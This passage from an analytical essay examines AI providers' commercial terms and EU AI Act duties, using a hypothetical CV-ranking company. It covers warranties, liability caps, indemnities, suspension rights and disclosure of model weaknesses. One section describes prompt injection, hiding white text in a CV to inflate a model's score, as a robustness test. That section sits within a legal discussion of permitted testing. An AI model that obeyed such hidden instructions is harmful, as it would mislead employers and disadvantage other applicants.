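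OpenAI's promise that its services will conform to the documentation gives customers some indirect help. If the documentation said that the model worked equally well in English and Maltese when it didn't, the ranking company could complain of a breach. But OpenAI could leave a weakness out of the documentation without breaking the promise. The promise may even discourage OpenAI from being precise, because vague documentation gives customers less to enforce.

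The audit reports are the only test evidence that OpenAI's agreement entitles customers to request. They cover the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls. They could help the ranking company with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and help an employer decide whether to trust OpenAI with applicants' CVs. They would not help with accuracy or bias, because an auditor can confirm that a company controls access to its servers without testing how its model scores older workers.

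Personal data is again the exception. Under the GDPR, a firm that processes personal data for another firm must notify that firm of a data breach without undue delay. If a hacker copied the applicants' CVs, the provider would have to tell the ranking company or the employer, whichever had hired it to process the data. The contracts impose no equivalent duty if the provider discovers that the model has been scoring those CVs wrongly for six months.

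### Notice when the model changes

OpenAI promises in its agreement to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" the functionality of the services. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice if it does. ConductAtlas recorded the same right to leave in the version dated 1 January 2026.

This right is narrow, because a new model version could do everything its predecessor did and still rank applicants differently. It might be more accurate on average but less accurate for people with gaps in their employment. OpenAI could reasonably say it had not reduced functionality, so it would not have to send the email. The clause also does not require notice before the update takes effect.

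Five business days is also a short time to decide. The ranking company might need 3,000 test CVs to find a rare failure, and it would have to run them, examine the results and discuss them with employers. If it left before finishing, it might abandon a good model, but if it waited, it would lose this right to leave.

Leaving could also be expensive. Under the May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately on termination, unless the customer terminates "for cause". The agreement does not define that phrase, and OpenAI could argue that it covers only breaches of contract. In the version for US government customers, which the government approved in April 2026, OpenAI promises a proportionate refund of unused fees if it discontinues services the customer has contracted for, but the standard May 2025 text contains no such promise.

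Copyright disputes can cause changes too. If OpenAI reasonably believes that a service is likely to face an infringement claim, it may obtain the necessary rights, modify the service or replace it. The customer must promptly comply with reasonable instructions, including to stop using the service. The ranking company might then need to retest its tool, even though the dispute has nothing to do with hiring.

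Model retirement creates similar problems, but is easier to plan for when the provider publishes dates. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, but its main commercial terms contain no such notice period. OpenAI's documentation has also listed shutdown dates. A customer could try to enforce them through OpenAI's promise that its services will conform to the documentation, but OpenAI can edit the documentation.

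Even with notice, the ranking company would have only 60 days to choose another model, repeat its tests, revise its instructions for use and inform employers. This would be easier if it had already tested an alternative. From December 2027, switching models might also make its tool lose the AI Act's exemption for tools that were already on the market.

### When the usage policy changes

The provider can change the customer's duties as well as the model. Anthropic published its latest usage policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into effect 35 days later. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice, from 21 October to 20 November. Within Anthropic's 35 days, a business that had relied on its exemption for business-to-business uses would have had to find qualified reviewers, change its product and renegotiate its own contracts. A downstream firm cannot change Anthropic's terms on its own, because both parties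 must sign any amendment that Anthropic does not make itself.

OpenAI customers with a signed order form have more protection from policy changes. The May 2025 agreement holds them to the policies in effect when they last entered into the agreement, placed an order or renewed. So a firm that signed an order form in September 2026 could probably keep the old usage policy until renewal. A firm with an identical product that ordered through a web page would probably have to follow the new rules immediately.

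### Passing on what the provider reveals

If a model provider privately told the ranking company about a weakness, the company would want to warn employers, but the confidentiality clauses could prevent it. Both contracts protect information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, even if it isn't labelled. Anthropic lets customers share such information only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. OpenAI's list also includes affiliates and contractors. Neither list includes the customer's own customers, who in this case are the employers.

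The terms make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies in December 2027, the company could use this exception to describe the weakness in its instructions for use, but it would have to notify the provider. Anthropic's terms would also require the company to cooperate with Anthropic's efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. Until Article 13 applies, the company needs either another legal duty to disclose or the provider's permission.

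The company has more freedom to share what it discovers for itself. Both contracts exclude independently developed information from confidentiality, and both treat the customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's own confidential information. The company can therefore share its test results with employers, but it should be more careful about publishing them. OpenAI's agreement forbids either party to make public statements about their relationship without written permission, so a public warning that named OpenAI as the company's supplier might break that clause, though a private email to employers would not.

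### Whether the company may test the model

If the provider does not share its test results, the company has to do more testing itself. The terms should allow most of the tests described in the previous section. OpenAI's policy expressly permits model evaluation and benchmarking, and submitting the same CV under different names is ordinary use of the service. Neither main contract requires a customer to get permission before checking whether a tool is accurate.

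Testing for deliberate attacks is riskier because Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to intentionally bypass or interfere with guardrails in its products without authorisation, and mentions prompt injection as an example. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, as the ranking company does when it adds white text to a CV to see whether the score rises.

The company has a good argument that this test is allowed, because it is designed to override the company's own instructions, not Anthropic's guardrails. The test also produces an inflated score, which is unlikely to be the kind of harmful output the ban is meant to prevent. The policy permits security testing of systems that a user owns, but only in its section on computer and network systems, and the ban on bypassing guardrails is in a different section. Anthropic may suspend customers on suspicion alone,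 so a cautious company would ask for authorisation first.

OpenAI's policy has a similar problem, because it forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. Read literally, the ban would cover almost any safety test the ranking company ran on its tool, since OpenAI did not ask for one. That reading would conflict with the permission for model evaluation and with OpenAI's requirement that customers evaluate accuracy. The ban more likely concerns attempts to make OpenAI's systems behave dangerously. The maker of a symptom checker might need to do something close to that, such as checking whether a determined user could get instructions for an overdose.

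The bans on reverse engineering are a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's definition covers attempts to extract a model or discover the source code or underlying components of its services, with an exception where the law requires one. Changing one detail of a CV and recording the new score does not obviously fall within that definition. Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering without defining it, which leaves more room for dispute.

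OpenAI also forbids customers to extract a model's protected reasoning by reverse engineering or by circumventing safeguards. This reasoning might help a customer judge whether the explanation given with a score reflects how the model reached that score. Without it, the customer has to work from inputs and outputs.

A customer that breaks OpenAI's restrictions by mistake can be suspended, and it loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement of usage policies could obstruct researchers. Downstream firms face much the same difficulty, and may avoid the most informative tests because they are unsure whether the provider would approve. A sentence permitting customers to test their own products as the law requires would remove most of the doubt and place little burden on the provider.

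### When the provider cuts off access

Both companies reserve broad rights to suspend a service. Anthropic may suspend it if it reasonably believes that the service is under attack, that a customer or user is breaking its rules, or that providing the service is unlawful or would materially increase its costs. It may also suspend the service if one of its suppliers cuts it off. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem ends, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

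OpenAI's May 2025 grounds for suspension are somewhat narrower. It may suspend the service if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or policies, or to prevent or end a security emergency. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, unless it reasonably needs to act sooner. In the US government version, OpenAI gives up the right to suspend the service solely because the customer has broken a policy, and may continue a suspension only for as long as reasonably necessary.

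In June 2026, customers lost access to two models without having done anything wrong. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

If the ranking company had built its tool on one of them, the government's order would clearly have justified the suspension under Anthropic's terms as of November 2026. Anthropic would not have had to give advance notice, offer a tested substitute or pay for lost business. Its promise to restore access "as soon as reasonably possible" would have applied only after the legal problem ended, so the ranking company could not have told employers when the tool would work again.

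The company could have switched to another model, but that would have created a new safety problem. If an employer had already scored 200 of its 300 applicants, and the replacement gave scores five points higher on average, the last 100 applicants would have had an unfair advantage. To avoid this, the company would have had to test the replacement for accuracy and bias, then rescore everyone. Pausing the tool would have been safer, but the employer would then have had to read 300 CVs by hand.

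OpenAI's terms would have produced a similar result. They let OpenAI suspend service when the law requires it, and they excuse both parties from liability for failures caused by government action, except failures to pay. A customer with a minimum spending commitment might therefore have had to keep paying for a service it could not use.

Although no contract could have made Anthropic ignore the export controls, a better one could have required it to tell customers promptly which models were affected, share test results for possible replacements and give regular updates. These terms would have shortened the interruption for a firm that needed to switch safely.

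Firms can also lose access for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. OpenAI said this was because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, citing its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking the contract. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, and described this as the maximum notice in the contract.

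In practice, the ranking company should test a second model before it needs one. Article 15 of the AI Act suggests backup plans as a way to make a high-risk system robust. Adding a second model could almost double testing costs, and its provider may have equally broad suspension rights, but the company is less likely to lose access to both models at once than to one alone. An open-weight model, which the company can download and run on its own servers, would offer more protection because it would not change or disappear without warning. The company would still have to follow the licence and find most of the model's weaknesses for itself.

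## Warranties, liability caps and indemnities

A change to the model can cost the CV-ranking company far more than retesting would. Suppose the company pays its model provider $60,000 a year. The provider updates the model, and the tool starts giving older applicants lower scores than younger ones with the same experience. Nobody notices for four months. Forty rejected applicants then sue the company for discrimination, claiming $50,000 each, or $2 million in total.

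To recover any of this from the provider, the company would normally have to find a promise that the provider broke, then check how far the contract limits damages. It would also have to check the indemnities, which set out who pays when third parties sue. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses, but a firm that signs them has to plan as if they will be enforced.

### Six providers' terms

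| Provider and date of terms | Promise about performance | General limit on damages | Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Services conform to the documentation | Twelve months' fees | Any related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | None | Twelve months' fees | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses |
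| Google Cloud (2024–2026) | Uptime only | Twelve months' fees; $5,000 for free services | Those arising from forbidden uses, including through AI agents |
| Microsoft (2024) | Uptime only | Twelve months' fees for the product concerned | Those alleging that its use broke the law or harmed someone |
| AWS (2024) | Uptime only | Twelve months' fees for the service concerned | Any about its own or its users' use of the service |
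| Mistral (May–September 2026) | None | A cap, which now also covers breaches of confidentiality | Those covered by the indemnity in its connectors terms |

OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the new text, which keeps the same exceptions to the cap. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes an exclusion of indirect damages that also matches the older wording. OpenAI probably kept its documentation warranty too, because the same wording appears in the OpenAI agreement that the US government approved in April 2026. That agreement omits the customer's indemnity, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has changed that clause for other customers.

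Microsoft and AWS use general cloud contracts that cover AI models alongside storage and computing, and both may have changed their terms since 2024. Like Google, they promise a level of uptime and credit the customer's bill if the service is offline too often. The ranking tool stayed online throughout the four months, so the company would get no credit.

A firm can have two contracts for one model. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) govern models that customers obtain through cloud companies or resellers. A firm that buys a Mistral model this way has to read both Mistral's terms and the seller's to work out which cover a fault.

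### What the providers promise

Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer also warrants that it has the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs. The ranking company therefore promises that it may send Anthropic the applicants' CVs but receives no warranty covering the scores.

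The company might get more help from section D.1, in which Anthropic agrees to comply with all laws that apply to its provision of the services. If a law required Anthropic to tell customers about a model's limitations and Anthropic did not, the company could argue that this also breached the contract. It could then claim damages itself without waiting for a regulator to act. It would still need to show that the missing information would have led it to find the age bias in time.

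OpenAI's documentation warranty goes further, but it applies only when the customer uses the services as the agreement requires. If recruiters had rejected applicants without reviewing their CVs, OpenAI could argue that the company had broken the usage policy and could not rely on the warranty.

A customer could claim damages for a broken warranty under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, because it does not limit the remedy to a repair or a refund, as many software contracts do. The customer could not insist on a repair, because OpenAI disclaims any promise to correct defects. It probably could not get its fees back, since they are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise.

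OpenAI adds disclaimers for particular products. Under its service terms of November 2026, customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare must not rely "primarily or solely" on the product's output when making decisions about a patient. OpenAI's financial products come with a warning that data and output may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated, and customers remain responsible for their decisions. These disclaimers cover the tasks customers buy the products for, so they will matter in most disputes about those products.

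Customers get the least contractual protection on preview products. OpenAI offers beta services without any warranty or indemnity, and in the May 2025 agreement it accepts no liability for them. A company that built its ranking tool on a preview model would have no claim under the contract, however bad the scores were.

### What a warranty is worth when the documentation lists errors

Suppose OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model can produce biased results, and an update then causes the model to underrate older applicants. OpenAI can argue that the model still conforms to its documentation, as the warranty requires, because the documentation warned of biased results. The warranty therefore covers fewer errors as OpenAI lists more of them in the documentation.

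A detailed list would still be useful, because a company warned that the model underrated applicants over 50 might be able to prevent the lawsuit altogether. A vague warning such as "may produce biased results" is broad enough to defeat most warranty claims about bias, but the company can't use it to work out which applicants to check.

The warranty is most useful for precise statements that a customer can test, such as the longest document a model accepts or the format in which it returns a score. OpenAI's developer documentation has also described dated "snapshots" of its models, which developers can select to keep the model's behaviour consistent. If the company had selected a snapshot and OpenAI had changed its behaviour anyway, the company would have a good argument that the service no longer conformed. The argument would be much weaker if the company had selected the model's general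 name, which can point to a newer version over time. A firm that has to keep a high-risk system consistent therefore has legal as well as technical reasons to select a snapshot.

Published test results are harder to use. Suppose OpenAI reports a 4% error rate on a benchmark, and the company measures 9% on its own CVs. OpenAI could answer that it reported the result of one test and never promised the same rate for CVs. The company would have a stronger case if it reran the benchmark on the updated model and also got 9%, but it might need test questions that OpenAI has not published.

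The warranty's scope also depends on how the contract defines documentation. In OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of the contract, the warranty covered documentation that OpenAI gave the customer or otherwise made "publicly available". A customer could have argued that this included a system card, the report on a model's abilities, risks and tests that a provider often publishes at release. Before relying on a system card today, a customer should check the definition in the current agreement.

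### What remains after the cap

If the company proved that the provider broke a promise and that the whole $2 million loss was recoverable, the cap would ordinarily limit the company's recovery to $60,000, or 3% of the claim.

Even this may not be worth pursuing. If the company had a one-in-four chance of proving a breach, its claim would be worth $15,000 on average, and it could easily spend more than that on lawyers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require arbitration. Under Anthropic's terms, the parties must first try to settle the dispute informally for up to 45 days. A single arbitrator then decides it, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else.

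The cap may also be lower than a year's normal fees, because OpenAI counts only what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the liability. If the company had signed up two months before the update and paid $10,000, the cap would be $10,000. A new customer therefore has the lowest cap while it knows the least about how the model behaves.

Anthropic's cap is less precise because it refers to fees paid "in the previous 12 months" without specifying the date from which to count back. Discrimination claims can take more than a year to emerge. If the company had stopped using Anthropic's services more than a year before making its claim, and an arbitrator counted back from the date of that claim, the cap would be zero. An arbitrator might well reject such a harsh reading, but a few extra words specifying the date would rule it out.

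A cloud provider's liability cap depends on which fees count toward it. Suppose the company paid AWS $60,000, of which $40,000 was for the model and $20,000 for storage. Under AWS's 2024 terms, the cap for a fault in the model would probably be $40,000, because only fees for the service that caused the liability count. Google's cap groups its cloud platform services together, so if the company had paid Google the same amounts, it could count the full $60,000.

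OpenAI's cap applies to each party's total liability under the agreement, so if a second update caused another lawsuit, the company would not necessarily get another $60,000.

### Losses that do not count

Before the cap applied, the company would have to show that the contract lets it recover the kind of loss it suffered. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude indirect loss, as does Mistral, according to ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*. Lawyers usually distinguish between losses that follow naturally from a breach and losses that depend on the customer's particular circumstances.

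Anthropic's terms exclude liability for lost profits, revenue, contracts and goodwill, and for the cost of buying substitute services, among other losses. If employers cancelled $300,000 of contracts with the downstream company and it spent $40,000 moving to another model, it probably could not recover either amount.

The $2 million might fall under the same exclusion. The company would argue that claims by applicants are a natural result of a faulty model in a hiring tool. The provider would answer that it sold a general-purpose model, and that the claims arose from the company's own decision to use it for hiring. If the provider won that argument, the company would recover nothing, even though the cap would have allowed it $60,000.

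### When the cap does not apply

OpenAI lifts both limits for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, which is roughly carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Suppose OpenAI's testers had reported before the update that the new model marked down older applicants, and OpenAI had released it without warning anyone. The downstream company could argue that this was gross negligence and claim the full $2 million.

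The company would need evidence of what the testers had found, which OpenAI would normally hold. The company has no contractual right to see internal test results, so it would have to ask for them during the arbitration. A public warning from OpenAI would weaken the company's case, because a provider that discloses a fault is less likely to have been grossly negligent.

Anthropic's terms have no similar exception. They state only one exception to the limits, for indemnities, although the limits apply only as far as the law permits. On the same evidence, the company might recover $2 million from OpenAI, but it could recover more than $60,000 from Anthropic only if the law overrode the contract. This may be the most important difference between the two contracts for a firm worried about a concealed safety problem.

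The May 2025 agreement treats leaked data differently. If OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality promises and exposed the applicants' CVs, the company could claim indirect losses such as lost profits. But the agreement lifts only the exclusion of indirect losses for these breaches, not the cap, so the company could still recover no more than $60,000.

ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 Mistral removed breaches of confidentiality from the exceptions to its liability cap, which left customers with less protection. A language model wrote this summary, so a customer should check it against both versions of the contract before relying on it.

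According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's customers could object to any material update within 30 days and stay on the old terms for up to twelve months. Mistral narrowed this right on 25 September 2026, but a customer that objected to the August change in time might still have an uncapped claim for a leak in the first half of 2027.

In the OpenAI agreement for US government customers, the cap does not apply to fraud or to personal injury or death caused by negligence. The injury exception could matter a great deal to a government hospital that uses a symptom checker. It would not help an agency that uses a biased tool to rank job applicants, because losing a job opportunity is not normally a personal injury. The agency would still have to prove fraud or gross negligence, or find a law that prevented OpenAI from limiting its liability.

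### Copyright claims

The providers offer far more protection against intellectual property lawsuits. Suppose a publisher sued the company for $2 million because the explanations beside the scores copied its career guides. Anthropic would have to defend the company and pay the judgment, unless an exclusion applied. Anthropic's indemnity covers paid use of the services, the data it used to train the model, and the outputs, and the liability cap does not apply to it. The company might therefore recover the whole $2 million over copied text, but at most $60,000 over biased scores.

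OpenAI also covers claims that a customer's use or distribution of API outputs infringes intellectual property, with six exclusions. For instance, the customer loses the protection if it disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features, or if it should have known that the output was likely to infringe. OpenAI does not cover its Prompt-to-Voice feature.

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or used it "in combination with products or services" not provided by OpenAI. This exclusion could affect almost every downstream provider. The ranking company, for example, displays scores and explanations in its own software, so it always combines OpenAI's output with another product. Read literally, the exclusion would leave the company with almost no protection.

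OpenAI probably means to exclude only claims that the combination causes. Anthropic's wording supports that reading more clearly, because it excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from a combination with other technology or content. If the publisher's text came straight from the model, the company's software would not have caused the infringement. A company that needs the protection should ask OpenAI to confirm this reading in writing.

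If an exclusion applies, the customer may have no other claim under the contract. OpenAI's current agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, makes the indemnities a party's only remedy when the other party violates a third party's intellectual property rights.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also bars the company from materially reducing its indemnity for outputs without the customer's written consent.

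### How the copyright indemnities developed

Most of these indemnities date from late 2023. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September, Google Cloud, OpenAI and AWS followed in October and November, and Anthropic did so in December. Copyright lawsuits had made business customers nervous, and within about four months five competing providers had agreed to take on much of the risk. Standard terms can therefore change quickly when enough customers share a concern.

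In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the terms of five AI developers. Its finding on Anthropic's indemnity no longer matches Anthropic's contract, so the comparison is now mainly useful as a historical record.

Pandit and colleagues' *Terms of (Ab)Use* is much newer, but it covers only consumer terms. Comparing contracts also cannot show how often providers pay claims or make private exceptions for large customers.

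Anthropic and OpenAI have not extended their indemnities to discrimination or injury claims. One possible reason is that copyright claims often concern the provider's own choice of training data, while discrimination depends partly on how a customer uses the model. That reason is weaker when a product worked well until the provider changed the model, though it may still be inefficient for the provider to carry that risk.

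### What the company may owe the provider

The applicants might sue the model provider as well as the company. They have no contract with the provider and might lose, but even an unsuccessful claim costs money to defend. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the company would have to cover, with no cap, any claim by outsiders related to its "Customer Applications", which include the ranking tool.

The company could owe the indemnity without having done anything wrong, because the indemnity lists claims about customer applications and content separately from breaches of the agreement. OpenAI does not exclude claims that result from its own mistakes. On a literal reading, the company would have to pay for an age bias that OpenAI introduced and that the company could not have foreseen.

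Suppose the court orders the company to pay $1.5 million and OpenAI to pay $500,000, and OpenAI's defence costs $200,000. The company could end up paying all $2.2 million. If it proved a breach of the documentation warranty, it might recover $60,000, leaving it $2.14 million worse off. Proof of gross negligence would remove the cap on its claim against OpenAI, but the agreement does not state that it would cancel the company's indemnity, so the company would still have to pay OpenAI under the indemnity and try to recover the money through its own claim.

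The indemnity Anthropic requires from customers is narrower, but it may still cover these lawsuits. Customers must cover claims "related to" their inputs and to forbidden uses. A CV is an input, so an applicant who complains about the model's score is arguably making a claim related to that input, even if the company followed every rule.

The company would have a good reply, because the indemnity in Anthropic's terms does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. If the applicants alleged that Anthropic had discriminated against them, the company could refuse to cover that part of the claim. It is less clear who would pay for Anthropic's defence before a court decided whether the allegation was true. The company would pay its own $1.5 million and might owe up to $700,000 more for Anthropic's share and legal costs.

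OpenAI's customers may have a smaller argument that they do not have to reimburse OpenAI if a court orders it to pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. OpenAI's older terms exempted indemnities from both the cap and the exclusion of indirect and punitive damages, but the May 2025 agreement exempts them only from the cap. The argument would fail if the customer had broken the agreement's use restrictions.

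Under both contracts, the party that gives an indemnity also controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers. A company with 40 employees could have to run a lawsuit for one of the largest AI developers. It would also need the developer's consent for some settlements. For example, Anthropic could reject a settlement that required it to admit wrongdoing or to keep checking its model for age bias, even if this was what the applicants wanted most.

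In its agreement for the US government, OpenAI has removed the clause that requires the customer to indemnify it. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded, so OpenAI had little choice if it wanted their business. The change is weak evidence that a private company could negotiate the same result, but it shows that OpenAI can sell its services without the clause.

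### The same claim under the other contracts

With Google Cloud, the company would probably recover nothing, because Google does not promise accurate or unbiased outputs. Even if the company found a broken promise, it could recover at most $60,000. If the lawsuit arose from a forbidden use, the company would have to indemnify Google. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that in October 2026 Google extended its use restrictions and indemnification clause to AI agents. Customers may not use the agents for "high-risk activities", but Google's contracts have used that phrase for activities where failure could cause death, injury or serious damage. A hiring tool can therefore be high-risk under the EU AI Act and still be allowed by Google.

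Under Microsoft's 2024 terms, the company could recover about as much but would have to pay for a wider range of claims. Customers had to defend Microsoft against claims that their use of a product broke the law or harmed someone, which is what the rejected applicants allege. AWS's 2024 indemnity was wider still, covering claims about the customer's use of the services even if no one alleged a breach. Under either provider's terms, the company could recover at most a year's fees for the service concerned.

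The company would also struggle to show that Mistral had broken a promise. Mistral AI's *Connectors terms*, which cover a feature that links its models to other software, disclaim any promise that Mistral's products are suitable for the customer's purposes or that Mistral will correct defects. They also require the customer to indemnify Mistral. If the company used the feature to collect CVs from employers' recruitment systems, it would have to check whether the indemnity covered the applicants' claims.

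### Passing the loss on

The company can put similar clauses in its own contracts. Suppose an employer pays $12,000 a year for the ranking tool, and the company limits its liability to a year's fees. If the applicants sued the employer and won $2 million, the employer could recover at most $12,000 from the company. It would be even less likely to recover anything from the model provider, because it has no contract with the provider.

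A cautious employer would ask for a higher cap, and the company would then have to promise more than its provider had promised it. If the company's liability to the employer were capped at $500,000 and the provider's liability to the company at $60,000, the company would carry at least $440,000 of the risk itself. The applicants have not agreed to any of these caps, so the company could not use them to reduce what it owed the applicants directly.

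Insurance is a more realistic source of money. A policy that covers professional mistakes or discrimination claims might pay much of the cost of the lawsuit, but the company would have to check the exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. An insurer willing to cover the ranking tool would probably ask how the company tests for bias and what it does when the model changes.

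## Laws that require model providers to inform downstream firms

The standard terms entitle the ranking company to almost no information about the model's weaknesses, but the law can oblige a model provider to share information that its contract does not mention. Three provisions of the EU AI Act do this:

| Provision | Who must inform whom | Applies from | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | A model provider must inform firms that build its model into an AI system | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | Open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk |
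| Article 25(2) | The seller of an AI system must inform a customer that turns it into a high-risk system | December 2027 | Sellers that clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| Article 25(4) | The supplier of a model or other component must agree in writing what it will give the provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 | Open-source components, but not foundation models |

The December 2027 dates apply to stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool. Only Article 53 applies today. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, "older" models are those that reached the market before 2 August 2025.

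### What Article 53 gives the ranking company

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to write information for firms that intend to integrate its model, keep it up to date and make it available to them. Because intending to integrate the model is enough, the ranking company can ask for this information before it accepts any terms. A firm also doesn't need a contract with the provider, so a company that buys the model through a cloud service can still ask the developer directly.

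Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to give downstream firms at least the information listed in Annex XII. This information must give firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The provider must also keep a fuller file, described in Annex XI, which it shows only to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises foundation models) and national authorities, and only on request. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* reproduces the shorter list. The two compare as follows:

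| Subject | For downstream providers (Annex XII) | For authorities on request (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Integration | Tools and instructions needed, software versions, maximum input size | Tools and instructions needed |
| Training and test data | Type, origin and how the provider curated them | The same, plus their amount and main characteristics, and methods for detecting bias |
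| Training methods and design choices | No | Yes, with reasons |
| Computing power and energy | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results | Not listed | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Not listed | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

Annex XII does not list evaluation results, which the ranking company needs most, or known failures, incidents at other customers, planned updates or retirement dates. A national authority investigating the ranking tool could ask the AI Office to obtain the model's evaluation results. The authority might then learn that the model underrates older applicants before the ranking company does, even though the company has to fix the problem.

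The company's best argument is based on the purpose of the information. Suppose the provider's own tests showed that the model scores CVs from people over 50 four points lower than equivalent CVs from younger people. A firm building a hiring tool could hardly have a good understanding of the model without knowing about this limitation. The provider might answer that it cannot describe every limitation for every possible use. That answer would be reasonable if the company had asked for a new test for age bias, but much weaker if the provider already had the result.

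The other part of the purpose is to enable the company to comply with the Act. The company cannot rely on this part to get help with the high-risk duties, because those duties do not yet bind it.

### Trade secrets

The provider could also refuse by claiming that the test results are a trade secret. Article 53(1)(b) applies "without prejudice to" the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It does not specify what happens when a downstream firm needs a trade secret to comply.

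The provider would have a strong case for withholding its source code or the exact mix of its training data, but a weaker one for withholding the four-point gap, because it could disclose the gap without revealing how it built the model. Article 53 also requires recipients to keep confidential any trade secrets they obtain under it, which suggests that legislators expected providers to share some.

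Like the contracts' confidentiality clauses, this could make it harder for the company to warn employers about the gap before December 2027.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific commitments. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers both annexes and marks which items are for downstream providers and which are only for authorities.

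Signatories commit to publishing contact details through which downstream providers can request information. They also commit to updating the documentation when the model changes, and to keeping old versions for ten years after the model's release. A downstream provider can ask for any additional information it needs to understand the model's relevant limitations or comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The reservation for trade secrets also applies to these requests.

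Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, the six companies whose contracts the previous section compared, all signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that has not signed the transparency chapter must still comply with Article 53 and find another way to show the Commission that it does, but its customers cannot count on an answer within 14 days.

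The right to additional information is more useful than anything in the providers' contracts, but the company has to know what to ask. If an update introduces an age bias, a signatory has to revise its documentation where the relevant information changes. The chapter does not require the signatory to alert each customer, so the company might find the new version only by checking the provider's website.

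OpenAI's answer may also come too late, since its customers have only five business days to leave after notice of certain updates. If the company asked about the update on the first day, OpenAI could answer on the fourteenth, a week after the right to leave had expired, and still meet its commitment under the Code.

The company is not a party to the Code, so it probably could not sue a signatory just for breaking it. Whether it could sue over a breach of Article 53 itself is less clear. The Act gives downstream firms no right to damages, but in Muñoz (2002) the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could enforce an EU regulation's quality standards against a competitor in civil proceedings. A downstream firm could try to extend that reasoning to Article 53. An Anthropic customer might also have the contract claim described in the previous section.

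### Open-source models

A provider does not have to inform downstream firms under Article 53(1)(b) if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so some models that companies call "open" may not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models.

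The exemption is based on the idea that firms can examine an open model themselves, but the ranking company could not tell from the weights what the developer's testers had found or what the training data contained. Even with the exemption, the developer must publish a summary of the training data.

### When a customer creates the high-risk system

Article 25(2) applies to a different kind of firm. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's seller has to help the employer comply.

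The original Act described this help in general terms. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that the help includes technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing, where relevant. This is the Act's clearest requirement that suppliers disclose faults they already know about. The requirement does not help the ranking company, which bought access to a model and built its own system.

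The seller does not have to do any of this if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Anthropic would struggle to use this exception for hiring, because its usage policy expressly allows candidate ranking with human review. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it allows some employment uses but forbids profiling.

The exception makes sense because a seller should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But it also lets a seller avoid the duty by banning hiring tools in one sentence of its usage policy, while a seller that allows them under careful conditions has to hand over its documentation. An employer that ignored the ban would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the seller's help.

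### The written agreement

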